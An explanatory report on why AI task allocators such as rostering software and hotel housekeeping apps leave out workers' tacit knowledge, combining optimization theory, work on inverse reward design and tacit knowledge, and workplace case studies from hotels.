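# Capturing workers' tacit knowledge when setting the objectives of AI task allocators

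## Task allocators, their objectives and tacit knowledge

A task allocator is software that decides who does which task, when, or in what order. Hotels use task allocators to assign rooms to housekeepers, delivery firms use them to order a driver's stops, and hospitals and shops use them to fill shifts. Many work by optimization. Someone chooses an objective, which is a quantity to minimize or maximize, such as travel time or labour cost, and sets constraints, which are conditions that every plan must meet. A solver (a general-purpose search program) then looks for the best plan that meets the constraints.

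Experienced workers tend to know of conditions that the allocator's model lacks, such as a service lift that is slow in the morning or a shop that takes no deliveries while the school next door lets out. If such a condition decides whether a plan works, it is called an omitted constraint. Because of omitted constraints, a plan can be optimal under the allocator's model but work poorly in practice. Finding them is only partly a technical problem, because workers have never put much of what they know into words, and some of it they could not put into words even if asked.

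Estimates of how common the software is depend a good deal on who answers the survey. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. According to an OECD brief on the results, 90% of firms in the United States, 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan had at least one such tool. These figures include firms whose only tool logs working hours. Tools that give instructions, including those that allocate schedules, activities and clients, are closer to task allocators, and 69% of the European firms and 25% of the Japanese ones had at least one.

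Workers report much less use of these tools than firms do. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) drew on a survey of 70,316 people and found that 24% of EU workers have their rosters or shifts allocated automatically, and 21% their tasks. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), using 2024 data, found that 18% of employees receive tasks from a computer program and 10% receive their hours from one. The gap between firms' and workers' reports is partly due to differing definitions, and partly because a firm counts as a user even if only one department uses the tool. None of these figures separates software that optimizes from software that repeats a fixed rota, so the share of people who work under a task allocator in the strict sense is probably even smaller.

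### The general form

*Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) describes a rostering program that entered routine use in May 2026 at the waterworks of Suita, a city in Osaka Prefecture. The inputs are staff records (employment category, grade, dates of employment), a list of holidays and closed days, and a list of fixed events such as leave, training and business trips. The output is a spreadsheet showing who works each day and who goes to the branch office, with a second sheet listing any shortfall in days off. For 14 staff over 245 days, the solver handled 20,968 variables and 51,897 linear constraints, and proved its roster optimal in about three minutes. The employee who draws up the rosters estimated that a month's roster used to take 12 to 18 hours and now takes two or three.

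Write $x$ for a plan. In a roster, $x$ is a long list of zeros and ones, one for each combination of day, worker and shift, with a 1 where that worker takes that shift. Write $c(x)$ for the cost of the plan. The allocator's problem is then

$$\min_x \; c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \in F, \qquad F = \{x : g_i(x) \le 0 \text{ for every listed constraint } i\}.$$

Each $g_i(x)$ is positive when the plan breaks constraint $i$. These are hard constraints: every plan must meet them. The set $F$ of plans that meet them all is the feasible set. A soft constraint is a condition that a plan may break at a price, and the price goes into the objective:

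$$\min_{x \in F} \; c(x) + \sum_j w_j\, v_j(x).$$

Here $v_j(x)$ measures how badly the plan breaks soft constraint $j$, and $w_j$ is the penalty weight for each unit of breach. *A study on constraint extraction and exception exclusion in care worker scheduling* (2025) uses about the simplest version possible, with no separate cost term and every weight set to 1. The solver minimizes the number of broken soft constraints without breaking any hard ones.

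At Suita the hard constraints include at least six staff on an ordinary weekday, exactly two people at the branch office each day, and at least one manager on duty. Having a second manager is desirable but not required, so it is a soft constraint. The weights run from 1 to 400,000. A day without a second manager carries a penalty of 1, while each day's departure from someone's contractual working week carries a penalty of 500. Since the hard constraint guarantees one manager, the total penalty for lacking a second cannot exceed 245 over the 245-day period. Going without a second manager every day is therefore penalized less than a single departure from a contractual working week.

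Nobody at the waterworks had a list of such weights to copy. In a research competition, the organizers announce them. The rules of the *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (2015), for example, set a penalty of 30 when a nurse who should have whole weekends on or off works only one day of a weekend. Kobayashi and colleagues instead tried sets of weights on operational data, consulted the employee responsible for the rosters, and kept the set whose rosters the staff found acceptable. The weights now reflect some of that employee's judgment, though probably nobody could have said that an uneven spread of Saturdays off should have a weight of 120,000.

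People decide whether a condition is a hard constraint, a soft constraint or absent from the model, and similar wishes can be treated differently. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) explains that the shifts nurses request there are mainly hard constraints. The Suita program reads a file of requested days off but doesn't use it in its constraints or its objective, although it does count leave that staff have entered as a fixed event. A proof of optimality, like the one the Suita solver produces, therefore applies only to the listed constraints and the chosen weights, and gives no information about conditions that nobody listed.

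### Four rooms on two floors

In this invented example, a housekeeper has four rooms to clean at 30 minutes each, two on floor 5 and two on floor 9, and the objective is total time. The model counts every move between rooms as 1 minute. That is right for two rooms on the same floor, but moving a loaded cart between floors takes 10 minutes. The rooms can be cleaned in 24 different orders, each with three moves, so the model estimates 4 × 30 + 3 × 1 = 123 minutes for every order.

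| Order of floors | Number of orders | Minutes in the model | Minutes in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One floor, then the other (5-5-9-9) | 8 | 123 | 132 |
| Out and back (5-9-9-5) | 8 | 123 | 141 |
| Alternating (5-9-5-9) | 8 | 123 | 150 |

The 24 orders are equivalent in the model, so which one the solver returns depends on incidental details of the solver. An order drawn at random takes 141 minutes on average, and alternating floors takes 18 minutes longer than the best order. If the work had to be done before new guests arrived at 140 minutes, all 24 orders would still be feasible in the model, but only the eight that complete one floor before starting the other would finish in time.

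The assumption behind this mistake appears in *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020), a textbook begun in 1977 and never finished. In its chapter on the basic model, the time a job needs does not depend on which jobs come before or after it. The chapter explicitly excludes change-over times because including them would lead to the travelling salesman problem, the notoriously hard task of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. This simplification is harmless for many machines, but it may not be for a person pushing a cart.

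Once somebody mentions the lift, the modeller can easily fix the model. Entering 10 minutes for a change of floor, or adding a penalty of 9 for each change, reproduces the true times exactly. Another option is to forbid more than one change of floor. On an ordinary day, all of these give the 132-minute plan. But if an early arrival needs one room on floor 5 first and a late sleeper means the other has to be left until last, the ban leaves no feasible plan, while the penalty still gives the 141-minute order. Someone therefore has to find out how firm a constraint is, as well as that it exists.

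### Tacit knowledge

The missing fact in the example fits in one sentence, but much of what skilled people know does not. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave the classic account of such knowledge in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), writing that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." The standard example is a cyclist, who can keep her balance for decades with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she does it. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Someone performing a skill attends to the whole performance and relies on the details without attending to them. Attending to the details disrupts the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

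Polanyi thought tacit knowledge could be made partly explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, and paying attention to the details can reveal more, but the account is always incomplete because it leaves out the knack of combining them. He also noticed that people recognize far more than they can describe. A witness who could describe a face only vaguely could still pick out its features from a British police file of 550 slides. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognized the man only from a film of him walking about. If the same is true of schedules, a worker who cannot list what makes a good one might still recognize a bad one, though perhaps only after seeing it carried out.

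Polanyi's "cannot tell" covers several obstacles. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, or it may never have occurred to them that the other person needed telling, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Examples are the housekeeper with the slow lift and a delivery driver who knows that a market blocks a certain loading bay on Thursdays but has never been asked about it.

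Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body. A housekeeper can swing a heavy cart round a tight corner, and can feel by the eighth bed that a ninth at the same pace will hurt, without being able to describe either. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of Collins's book on the subject, describes collective tacit knowledge as located in society rather than in the individual. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but not the judgment of how far a finished loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Allocated work involves many such standards. A team works out together how clean a room must be on a day when the hotel is full, or whose turn it is for the unpopular floor after a bad week, and a newcomer picks this up by belonging to the team.

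Collins holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee a way to do so for collective knowledge. The problem is somewhat easier for task allocators, because they assign the work rather than do it. To account for a housekeeper's bodily skill, an allocator needs only measures of its effects, such as how many minutes a bed takes or how many heavy rooms in a row are too many, and a stopwatch or a few weeks of records can supply these. Group standards are harder to capture, because they shift with circumstances and a fixed number is accurate only for a while. Collins also stresses that the three kinds usually occur together, and to an outsider trying to acquire them they look and feel the same.

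For these reasons, it is practical to use "tacit knowledge" more broadly than Polanyi did, to mean whatever a person can use to do a job but has not stated or cannot readily state. This includes the driver's knowledge of the blocked loading bay, which an ordinary question might bring out.

### Facts, preferences and interests

When a housekeeper says the alternating plan "won't work", she may mean several things. She may be reporting a fact about feasibility, such as that moving the cart between floors takes 10 minutes. Someone else can check this by riding the lift, and the time will be about the same whoever pushes the cart.

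She may instead be expressing a preference. The work takes 132 minutes whether she starts on floor 9 or floor 5, and she would rather finish near the staff room. No measurement will confirm or refute this preference, and her colleague may want the opposite. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, describes rostering as covering the required hours and adds that the models typically account for personal preferences about working time and days off. A preference usually belongs among the soft constraints, where its weight determines how much one person's wish counts against another's.

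Conflicting interests are harder to handle. Suppose the hotel sets the daily quota of rooms from the model's times. The housekeeper gains from a larger figure for the lift and might say 15 minutes, while her manager gains from a smaller one. Even if both agree on 10, they can still disagree about who should benefit from the 18 minutes that a better order saves. The hotel could add work, or the housekeeper could slow down. Milanez, in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, treats the two sides separately in an experiment at three German manufacturing firms, with productivity as the outcome for the firm and job quality as the outcome for workers. A single objective $c(x)$ combines them, so whoever writes it decides how much each counts. Better questioning can reveal such a conflict, but resolving it takes bargaining or a decision by someone with authority.

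The three also need different corrections when they are wrong. A modeller can correct a mistaken fact by measuring, but has to correct a misjudged preference by talking again with the person who holds it. Entering "floor 9 first" as a hard constraint because one housekeeper likes it rules out half of the eight good orders for everybody.

### What counts as finding a constraint before deployment

Claims that a technique "captures" workers' knowledge are hard to compare unless they refer to something countable. One candidate is the share of the constraints that matter which a technique finds before the system binds anyone. Let $M$ be the set of omitted constraints that matter and $B$ the set of constraints found while no one yet has to follow the plans. The share is

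$$R = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|M|}.$$

Discoveries made during a shadow run, a trial in which people inspect the allocator's plans without having to follow them, count towards $B$, but those that follow from a missed delivery or a strained back do not. A constraint matters if leaving it out changes the plan enough for someone to care, which requires a threshold. Any sensible threshold would include the 10-minute lift and exclude a ten-second difference between two corridors. A technique also needs a second score, the share of the constraints it reports that are real, because otherwise it could score well by recording everything people say.

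The share of $M$ that a technique recovers is hard to measure because no one has a full list of $M$. Some of the constraints in $M$ surface after launch, but a share based on those is only an upper bound, which falls as more surface. Experimenters can get an exact figure by deleting known constraints from a finished model and counting how many the technique recovers, but this tests only constraints that someone had already managed to write down.

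The Yamanashi hospital illustrates the limits of capturing tacit knowledge in advance. The developers began with a typical model for Japanese hospitals and corrected it with the head nurses, which brought out much of what the nurses could readily state. Then, for about a year, they generated schedules for the obstetrics and gynaecology ward every four weeks, had its head nurse point out anything unacceptable or unnatural, and revised the model. Nabeshima and colleagues report that implicit knowledge often emerged only at this stage. The published model has 13 families of constraints. At least two of them, one that places weekly rest days next to requested leave and one that evens out workloads, came from comments by nurses who were already using the system. By this crude count, the developers had found at most 11 of the 13 families, or about 85%, before the nurses began using the system,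 despite a year of work with people who wanted it to succeed. The developers call the model "inherently incomplete" and gave head nurses tools to correct its schedules by hand.

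## Theory of why objectives leave out what workers know

A condition like those the Yamanashi developers missed can be absent from a model for at least six reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. For example, a better interview won't help if the software has nowhere to store the answer. Each reason has a test that distinguishes it from the others, but the tests only work once somebody has noticed the omission, such as when a worker rejects a plan.

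### Six causes of omission

Suppose the housekeeper in the four-room example refuses to alternate between floors, and the hotel wants to know why the slow lift wasn't in the model. The easiest explanation to check is that the designer knew about the lift and left it out to save money. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a theoretical paper on incomplete objectives, names high engineering costs as one source of incompleteness, alongside designers' errors and things of value that are hard to measure. Lenstra and Shmoys made a similar choice about change-over times. If the exclusion was deliberate, the lift usually appears in a requirements list or a meeting note, or the designer can describe it when asked.

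The rule may also be newer than the model. Perhaps the lift was quick when the modeller timed it, and then a restaurant on the top floor began using it for deliveries. Questioning workers before launch couldn't have revealed the rule, because it didn't exist yet. If this is the cause, the plans will have worked until a certain day and then stopped working. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, an anthropological study of people using a photocopier with a computerized help system, treats this as normal for plans. People plan before they know the circumstances in which they will act, so plans have to be vague to leave room for events nobody can foresee.

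Sometimes the database has no field for the condition. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, write that people always see work "through a selection of indicators", such as straining muscles or a finished product. An allocator's indicators are the columns of its database. Nardi and Engeström (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, their introduction to the same journal issue, list the three kinds of invisibility that Star and Strauss discuss. Employers may treat the worker as a non-person, as happens to domestic workers. The work may fade into the background, as much of nursing does. Or formal indicators may take the place of both the people and the work. This third kind matters most for allocators. A hotel's database may list a room as "checked out" without recording that twelve children had a party in it. Comparing a plan that worked with one that failed, column by column,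 can reveal a missing field. If the two plans agree in every column, no rule based on those columns could have told them apart. The slow lift does not involve a missing field, since the room numbers already show the floor.

Objectives often leave out what workers know because nobody asked them. This was the cause if workers mention the lift as soon as someone asks what makes a room list hard to follow. Nardi and Engeström describe a study by Michael Muller of directory-assistance operators at the telephone company US West. Managers missed how much operators did to make sense of callers' muddled requests because they had preconceptions about the job, and researchers missed it because they had used methods suited to repetitive tasks. The idea of a standard call led to a poor design for a partly automated system. Muller warned that such methods "do not let the researcher know that something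 has been left out." Workers may also leave things out of their own accounts. In the same journal issue, Diana Forsythe reports that artificial intelligence researchers described their work as programming or system design and consistently left out meetings, which they didn't regard as real work. A pointed question may therefore bring out what a general one misses.

Other rules don't emerge even then, because the worker cannot state them. Suchman begins with Thomas Gladwin's contrast between two ways of crossing the open sea. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the side of the boat. He can point to his objective at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argues that all action is essentially like this, even when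 people have a plan, and that when they describe it later, they make what they did fit the plan and leave out the improvising. So even a worker's fluent answer may be incomplete. The test for a suspected rule is to show the worker pairs of plans that differ only in whether they break it. If she reliably prefers the same kind but can give no reason, or gives one that doesn't fit her choices, she is using a rule that she cannot state.

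Finally, a worker may know the rule and withhold it. A housekeeper might save 30 minutes a day with a shortcut that depends on doing her rooms in a certain order. If she explains why the order matters, the hotel can add a room to her quota, and she does more work for the same pay. If she keeps quiet, the allocator may change the order and make the shortcut unusable. Nardi and Engeström note that revealing work can have drawbacks. They also describe Libby Bishop's argument that small deceptions let people rearrange their schedules when they need to, and that making everything explicit would end this. This suggests a motive for silence but doesn't show how common it is. One way to test for concealment is to ask again with the stakes changed, for instance after a written guarantee that quotas will stay the same. A worker who was hiding the rule may then reveal it, but the guarantee won't help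 one who cannot state it. Continued silence is only weak evidence that she cannot state the rule, because she may not believe the guarantee.

Several causes can apply at once. For example, the hotel may never have asked about children's parties, and it would have had no field to record the answer.

### Why optimization makes an omission worse

Human planners also leave rules unwritten, but this does less harm. Someone planning by hand compares only a few plans, perhaps starting from last week's, and may follow an unwritten rule out of habit. A solver in effect compares vastly more plans and keeps the one that scores best on its objective, and a plan that breaks an unwritten rule often scores well.

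Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. One candidate plan in ten breaks an unlisted rule. Valid plans cost between 100 and 200 and rule-breaking plans between 80 and 180, with every cost in each range equally likely. A plan drawn at random breaks the rule 10% of the time. Now draw 100 plans independently and keep the cheapest. Only a rule-breaking plan can cost less than 100, and each draw has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 chance of producing one. The chance that at least one of the 100 draws does so is

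$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87,$$

and whenever that happens, the cheapest plan breaks the rule. The full probability is slightly higher, because a rule-breaking plan can also be the cheapest at a cost above 100. At any given cost between 100 and 180, one plan in ten breaks the rule, and a single plan has a 0.18 chance of costing more than 180. For $n$ draws the probability is therefore

$$P_n = (1 - 0.98^n) + 0.1\,(0.98^n - 0.18^n).$$

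| Plans compared | Chance that the cheapest breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 500 | over 99.9% |

This result depends on the rule-breaking plans being 20 cheaper. If both kinds of plan cost between 100 and 200, the cheapest breaks the rule 10% of the time, however many plans the solver compares. If rule-breaking plans instead cost between 120 and 220, the cheapest of 100 plans almost never breaks it. In practice, breaking a rule tends to lower a plan's modelled cost, because rest breaks, extra helpers and detours all take time, which the model counts as a cost. The four-room example is an exception, because good and bad orders have the same cost in the model.

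A real solver doesn't draw plans at random, and this can make matters worse. Let $G$ be the set of plans in the feasible set $F$ that also obey the omitted rule. Then

$$\min_{x \in F} c(x) \;\le\; \min_{x \in G} c(x).$$

If every plan that obeys an omitted rule scores strictly below the best plan the model allows, a solver that finds the true optimum always returns a rule-breaking plan, however rare such plans are. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to repair flawed optimization models, gives a small example. A manufacturer makes $x$ motors and $y$ machines, and each machine needs a motor. The model maximizes $2x + 5y$ subject to $2x + 3y \le 10$ and $x + y \le 4$, but omits the rule $x \ge y$. Of the 13 whole-number plans that the model allows, only four have more machines than motors. The optimum is one of those four, with three machines, no motors and a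 value of 15. The best plan that obeys the rule makes two of each and has a value of 14.

An omission may be harder to notice in an inventory plan than in a factory that makes machines without motors. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of errors in optimization models written by language models, describes code that leaves out the equation carrying stock over from one period to the next. The plan can then use stock that was never bought or produced, which makes it look unrealistically cheap, while the program still seems to solve the intended problem.

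Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a related result for objectives. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but the objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, so the state would not be optimal.

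If a roster's objective counts only labour cost and the sole rule about rest is a minimum of 11 hours between shifts, gaps will shrink towards 11 hours wherever a longer gap costs money. How much harm that does depends on the minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that ending at the minimum may not be a bad outcome, and their proof that people end up arbitrarily badly off requires the minimum for at least one attribute missing from the objective to be low enough. A well-chosen hard constraint can therefore limit the damage from leaving an attribute out. The proof also assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others, which is false for many things workers care about. For example, ending a shift far from the staff room saves a hotel nothing.

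### Inverse reward design

If stated objectives are usually incomplete, software could treat them as evidence of what people want rather than a definition of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a formal method for robots. The method infers the reward (the objective to maximize) that a designer intended from the reward the designer wrote and the situations the designer wrote it for.

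A plan has a list of measurable features $\phi$, such as minutes spent or distance covered, and its score is the weighted sum $w^\top \phi$. The designer writes down weights $\tilde w$ with a training environment $\tilde M$ in mind. The intended weights $w^*$ may differ. The inference first runs a planner with the written weights in the training environment and records the average features of the resulting plans, $\tilde\phi$. It then assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the situations they considered:

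$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right).$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any particular weights $w$ are the intended ones:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the prior probability of $w$, and $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every objective the designer could have written. Dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$ keeps weights from being rated probable just because they give every plan a high score. Calculating it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each of those objectives, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. The planner then samples weights from the resulting distribution and chooses the plan whose worst score across the sample is highest.

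Suppose the designer of the hotel's allocator tested it only on room lists that each covered a single floor. The features are cleaning time, number of moves and number of floor changes, and the written objective gives floor changes no weight. No floor changes occurred in testing, so a heavy penalty for them would have produced the same plans as no penalty, and the inference leaves both as probable as before. When a list covers two floors, the planner allows for the heaviest plausible penalty, so it finishes one floor before starting the other and reaches the 132-minute plan, although nobody mentioned the lift.

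Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with a target to reach. The test map added 5% lava, which the written reward didn't penalize. A planner that took the reward literally tended to drive through the lava. A cautious planner that used the method's inference avoided it.

In that test the features included an indicator for lava, which is a generous assumption. A harder version provided only 50 simulated sensor readings for each cell. When the written reward was a function of those raw readings, the cautious planner still avoided lava, because lava produced readings unlike those of familiar terrain. When a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse. The classifier labelled some lava cells as target, and the labels hid the difference between lava and safe ground.

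The method can therefore cope with a condition that nobody named only if the condition is reflected in the inputs. If the hotel's model leaves out the number of floor changes, all 24 orders have the same features, 120 minutes of cleaning and three moves. Every possible set of weights then gives them the same score, so the planner has no basis for choosing cautiously among them.

Inverse reward design has two further limits that matter for workplaces. First, cautious planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and the hotel's allocator would likewise avoid a fast new lift. Second, the method assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true objective. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states this assumption explicitly. In the hotel, however, the housekeeper knows the objective. The method guards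 against situations that the designer never considered, but it can be misled by ones that the designer considered and misunderstood. For example, if the designer had tested the allocator on two-floor lists and seen nothing wrong with alternating between floors, the method would have treated this as evidence that floor changes hardly matter.

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate objective for each environment and combines them into one estimate, so no single objective has to suit every case. This provides more evidence, but all of it still comes from the designer.

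Detecting that something is missing from the feature list is a separate problem. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, objected that methods such as inverse reward design choose among the available objectives without checking whether any of them is right. Their method estimates $\beta$ along with the weights. If a person keeps pushing a robot's arm closer to the table and no available objective explains the pushes, the estimate of $\beta$ falls, which signals a gap in the model. The signal can fail when there is little data, because a wrong objective may explain a single push well enough.

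Once a gap is apparent, a person can teach the robot the missing feature by guiding it from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak, as in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020). Bouscary and colleagues instead use a language model to propose missing variables and constraints based on how users changed earlier plans. They tested the method on 38 deliberately flawed models. With the best of three language models, it recovered a model equivalent to the intended one in at least one of five runs for 78.9% of the flawed models. The method needs plans that users have already overridden, so it can find an omission before launch only if users correct plans in a shadow run.

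*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses an ambiguity that remains even when the feature is on the list. If a person demonstrates a task several times and the distance to a laptop varies widely, she may not care about the distance, or she may have been too busy keeping a cup upright to control it. The demonstrations alone don't show which is true. The method identifies features that vary more than they would if she were attending to them, shows her which ones are uncertain, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. A dispatcher's past routes contain the same ambiguity, and a question about the specific feature could resolve it before launch. The method still needs a list of candidate features, so it would not discover the lift if floor changes were missing from the list.

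### When leaving something out is sensible

Some omissions do not need to be fixed. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which need not show every relevant detail because the traveller can also look at the terrain. A room list without a fixed order works the same way. The housekeeper knows about the lift, so she groups the rooms by floor and finishes in 132 minutes. Leaving the lift out of the model does not affect the order in which she works.

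This holds only if the worker can see what the model lacks and is free to act on it without disrupting anyone else's plan. A housekeeper whose app reveals one room at a time can't see the rest of the list or choose the order. Letting housekeepers choose the order also doesn't correct the numbers that managers take from the model. If the hotel sets the day's quota from the estimate of 123 minutes, the housekeeper falls nine minutes behind even with the best order.

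An omission can also be harmless when workers have no freedom. If the model's best plan already obeys the unlisted rule, adding the rule changes nothing. Otherwise, the designer can compare the loss with the effort of modelling the rule. Under an app that fixes the order, the loss from the lift averages nine minutes a day if the solver picks among the 24 orders at random, or 37.5 hours over 250 working days. Entering one lift time takes a few minutes, so it is clearly worth doing. A corridor that adds ten seconds once a day adds about 42 minutes a year, and few hotels would pay a modeller to include it.

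Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an incomplete objective can still leave people better off if the objective includes the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, the optimizer wastes no resources, and the new state stays close to the old one. As the state moves further away, other attributes begin to matter more, and somebody has to revise the objective. For a roster, this suggests limiting how much each new version differs from the last and asking staff about it before making further changes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any error in an objective, however small, means that some catastrophic objective fits the specification equally well. It adds that the catastrophic objective in the proof is not a natural one, and that the most natural objectives should be well aligned if the specification is strict.

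The case for simplification is strongest when the designer knows what the model lacks. A hotel can weigh 37.5 hours a year against a few minutes of modelling only after someone has told its managers about the lift. Of the six causes of omission, only deliberate exclusion guarantees that the designer knew what was being left out when building the model.

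## What observers found in workplaces run by task allocators

When a task allocator launches with a constraint missing, the workers who follow its plans are often the first to notice. Reporters, researchers and one official inquiry have recorded what these workers noticed in hotels, taxis, warehouses and ambulances. Nearly all of these accounts date from after launch, and many come from places where something had already gone wrong.

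### Hotel housekeeping

HotSOS Housekeeping, an app sold by the travel-technology company Amadeus, ranks the hotel rooms that need cleaning based on which guests have checked out, who has asked to check in early and which guests are VIPs. Housekeepers used to carry a paper list and choose the order themselves, but now a handheld device shows them their next room. In 2018, two years after the app arrived at the Philadelphia Marriott Downtown, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hotel housekeeping on demand* quoted three housekeepers there about the change. Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks* quoted one on the Las Vegas Strip and two from the Palm Springs area of California.

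The most common complaint is about distance. Elsa Roldan, 64, whose Las Vegas hotel adopted the app in 2019, had to push a heavy cart onto crowded lifts and cross several floors to reach rooms as guests checked out. She sometimes spent 20 minutes travelling, when she might otherwise have taken a toilet break or a quick lunch. The Philadelphia hotel covers a whole city block, so the walk can be long even on one floor. Housekeepers there usually saw only a few assignments at a time, so they could not plan a route.

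The ranking also doesn't account for how dirty a room is. Luz Nuñez, who works at a resort near Palm Springs, has to earn 420 credits a day, each worth roughly a minute of cleaning, or about seven hours in total. The quota allows no extra time when a child has wet the bed or guests have come back from the Coachella music festival and left glitter in the carpet. "The phone doesn't know how dirty the room is," she told Proof News. When she worked without the app, a "do not disturb" sign gave her spare minutes for the next room. Now another room appears on her phone instead. The app removed this unplanned slack without adding any time for dirty rooms.

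Housekeepers also could no longer use what they knew about guests. Kat Payne, in Philadelphia, used to clean occupied rooms in the morning and leave checkouts for later, because occupied rooms were quicker and guests who had gone out liked to come back to a clean room. Her colleague Edith Santos, with 24 years at the hotel, would start on a room as soon as she saw the guest leave. The app has no record of a guest leaving the room, so it may send a housekeeper to the far end of the floor, where a guest who is still in the room asks her to come back later.

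Flores, a housekeeper in the Palm Springs area who gave only her surname, has no such complaints. She hurries to a room if the app tells her to, and finds it handy to have the day's assignments in a list and to order a bedsheet by pressing a button. She mostly praises the list and the messaging, which a hotel could keep while changing how the app ranks rooms.

Amadeus claims in a promotional video that the app raised housekeepers' productivity "by double digits" and saves hotels an average of $166 per room per year through extra rooms cleaned, incidents prevented and paper saved. The finance chief of Host Hotels and Resorts, part-owner of the Philadelphia hotel, told investors in 2017 that productivity was up and that a tech tool had made housekeeping more efficient. An Amadeus spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that each hotel can adapt the app and that the company offers to send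 staff to help. The productivity figures and the housekeepers' accounts could both be true. Nuñez logs her ten-minute breaks but works through them for fear of missing her quota. This would raise the number of rooms she cleans per shift, and the app's records would show breaks she never took.

The best-known attempt to change the app took place in Las Vegas. In 2019 the Culinary Workers Union Local 226, which represents some 60,000 hotel workers in Las Vegas and Reno, raised the problem with the biggest employers on the Strip. At about a dozen meetings, housekeepers described to managers what a day with the app was like. Ted Pappageorge, the union's secretary-treasurer, says they were able to show that sending attendants all over the hotel was costing the company efficiency. In late 2022 the employers agreed to use a software feature that mostly keeps housekeepers near their stations, and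 to let them choose the order of their assigned rooms. According to Roldan, they can also clean a vacant room that isn't on their list. The right to work in set areas appears again among the gains from later contract talks in the Culinary Union's *Victory! Tentative agreement reached with MGM Resorts, Caesars Entertainment, & Wynn Resorts!*

The agreements keep housekeepers near their stations, which adds a distance constraint to the software, and let them choose the order of their rooms. The second remedy leaves dirt and guests' movements out of the model and relies on the housekeeper, who can see them, much as Suchman's traveller uses the terrain to fill in what the map leaves out. Proof News gives no figures for walking or productivity before and after the change, so it is unclear how much either remedy helped. The talks covered monitoring as well as facts the software lacked. The union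 got the app's GPS tracking switched off, but the app still times each room, and Roldan remains suspicious of it.

### A hotel where housekeepers choose the order

In *Working Together*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a unionized, mid-sized hotel on the US West Coast that had already made similar changes. They spent three days there in May 2023 and interviewed 60 people, 37 of them housekeepers. The hotel had used an app, UpKeep (a pseudonym), for 15 years to assign rooms and pass on guests' requests. In its usual form, UpKeep is designed to return particular rooms to guests as fast as possible, so it may put a VIP's room first wherever that room is.

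The union contract lets housekeepers at this hotel choose their own order, but the app has no proper setting for this. Managers therefore gave every room the same priority points, and housekeepers can press "come back later" until the room they want appears. They still have to clean VIP rooms when the app assigns them. The hotel also avoids much of the travel that Roldan described. Each floor has about 30 rooms, usually shared by two housekeepers who clean 14 rooms each, and carts stay on the floor. Under contracts of this kind, a housekeeper who has to move between several floors can get a smaller quota to make up for the travel.

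A dispatcher still assigns extra rooms by hand during the day. Spektor and colleagues watched the dispatcher, whom they call Dana, replace rooms whose guests didn't want service with rooms from a list of 33 unassigned ones. Dana recognized all 38 housekeepers on duty by voice, knew their seniority and their sections of the hotel, and counted their credits in her head. She had a printed list of sections but found it confusing and didn't use it. A modeller who had asked for the rules might have received that list. Dana's method also had drawbacks, as she had one screen for several systems and housekeepers complained of long waits.

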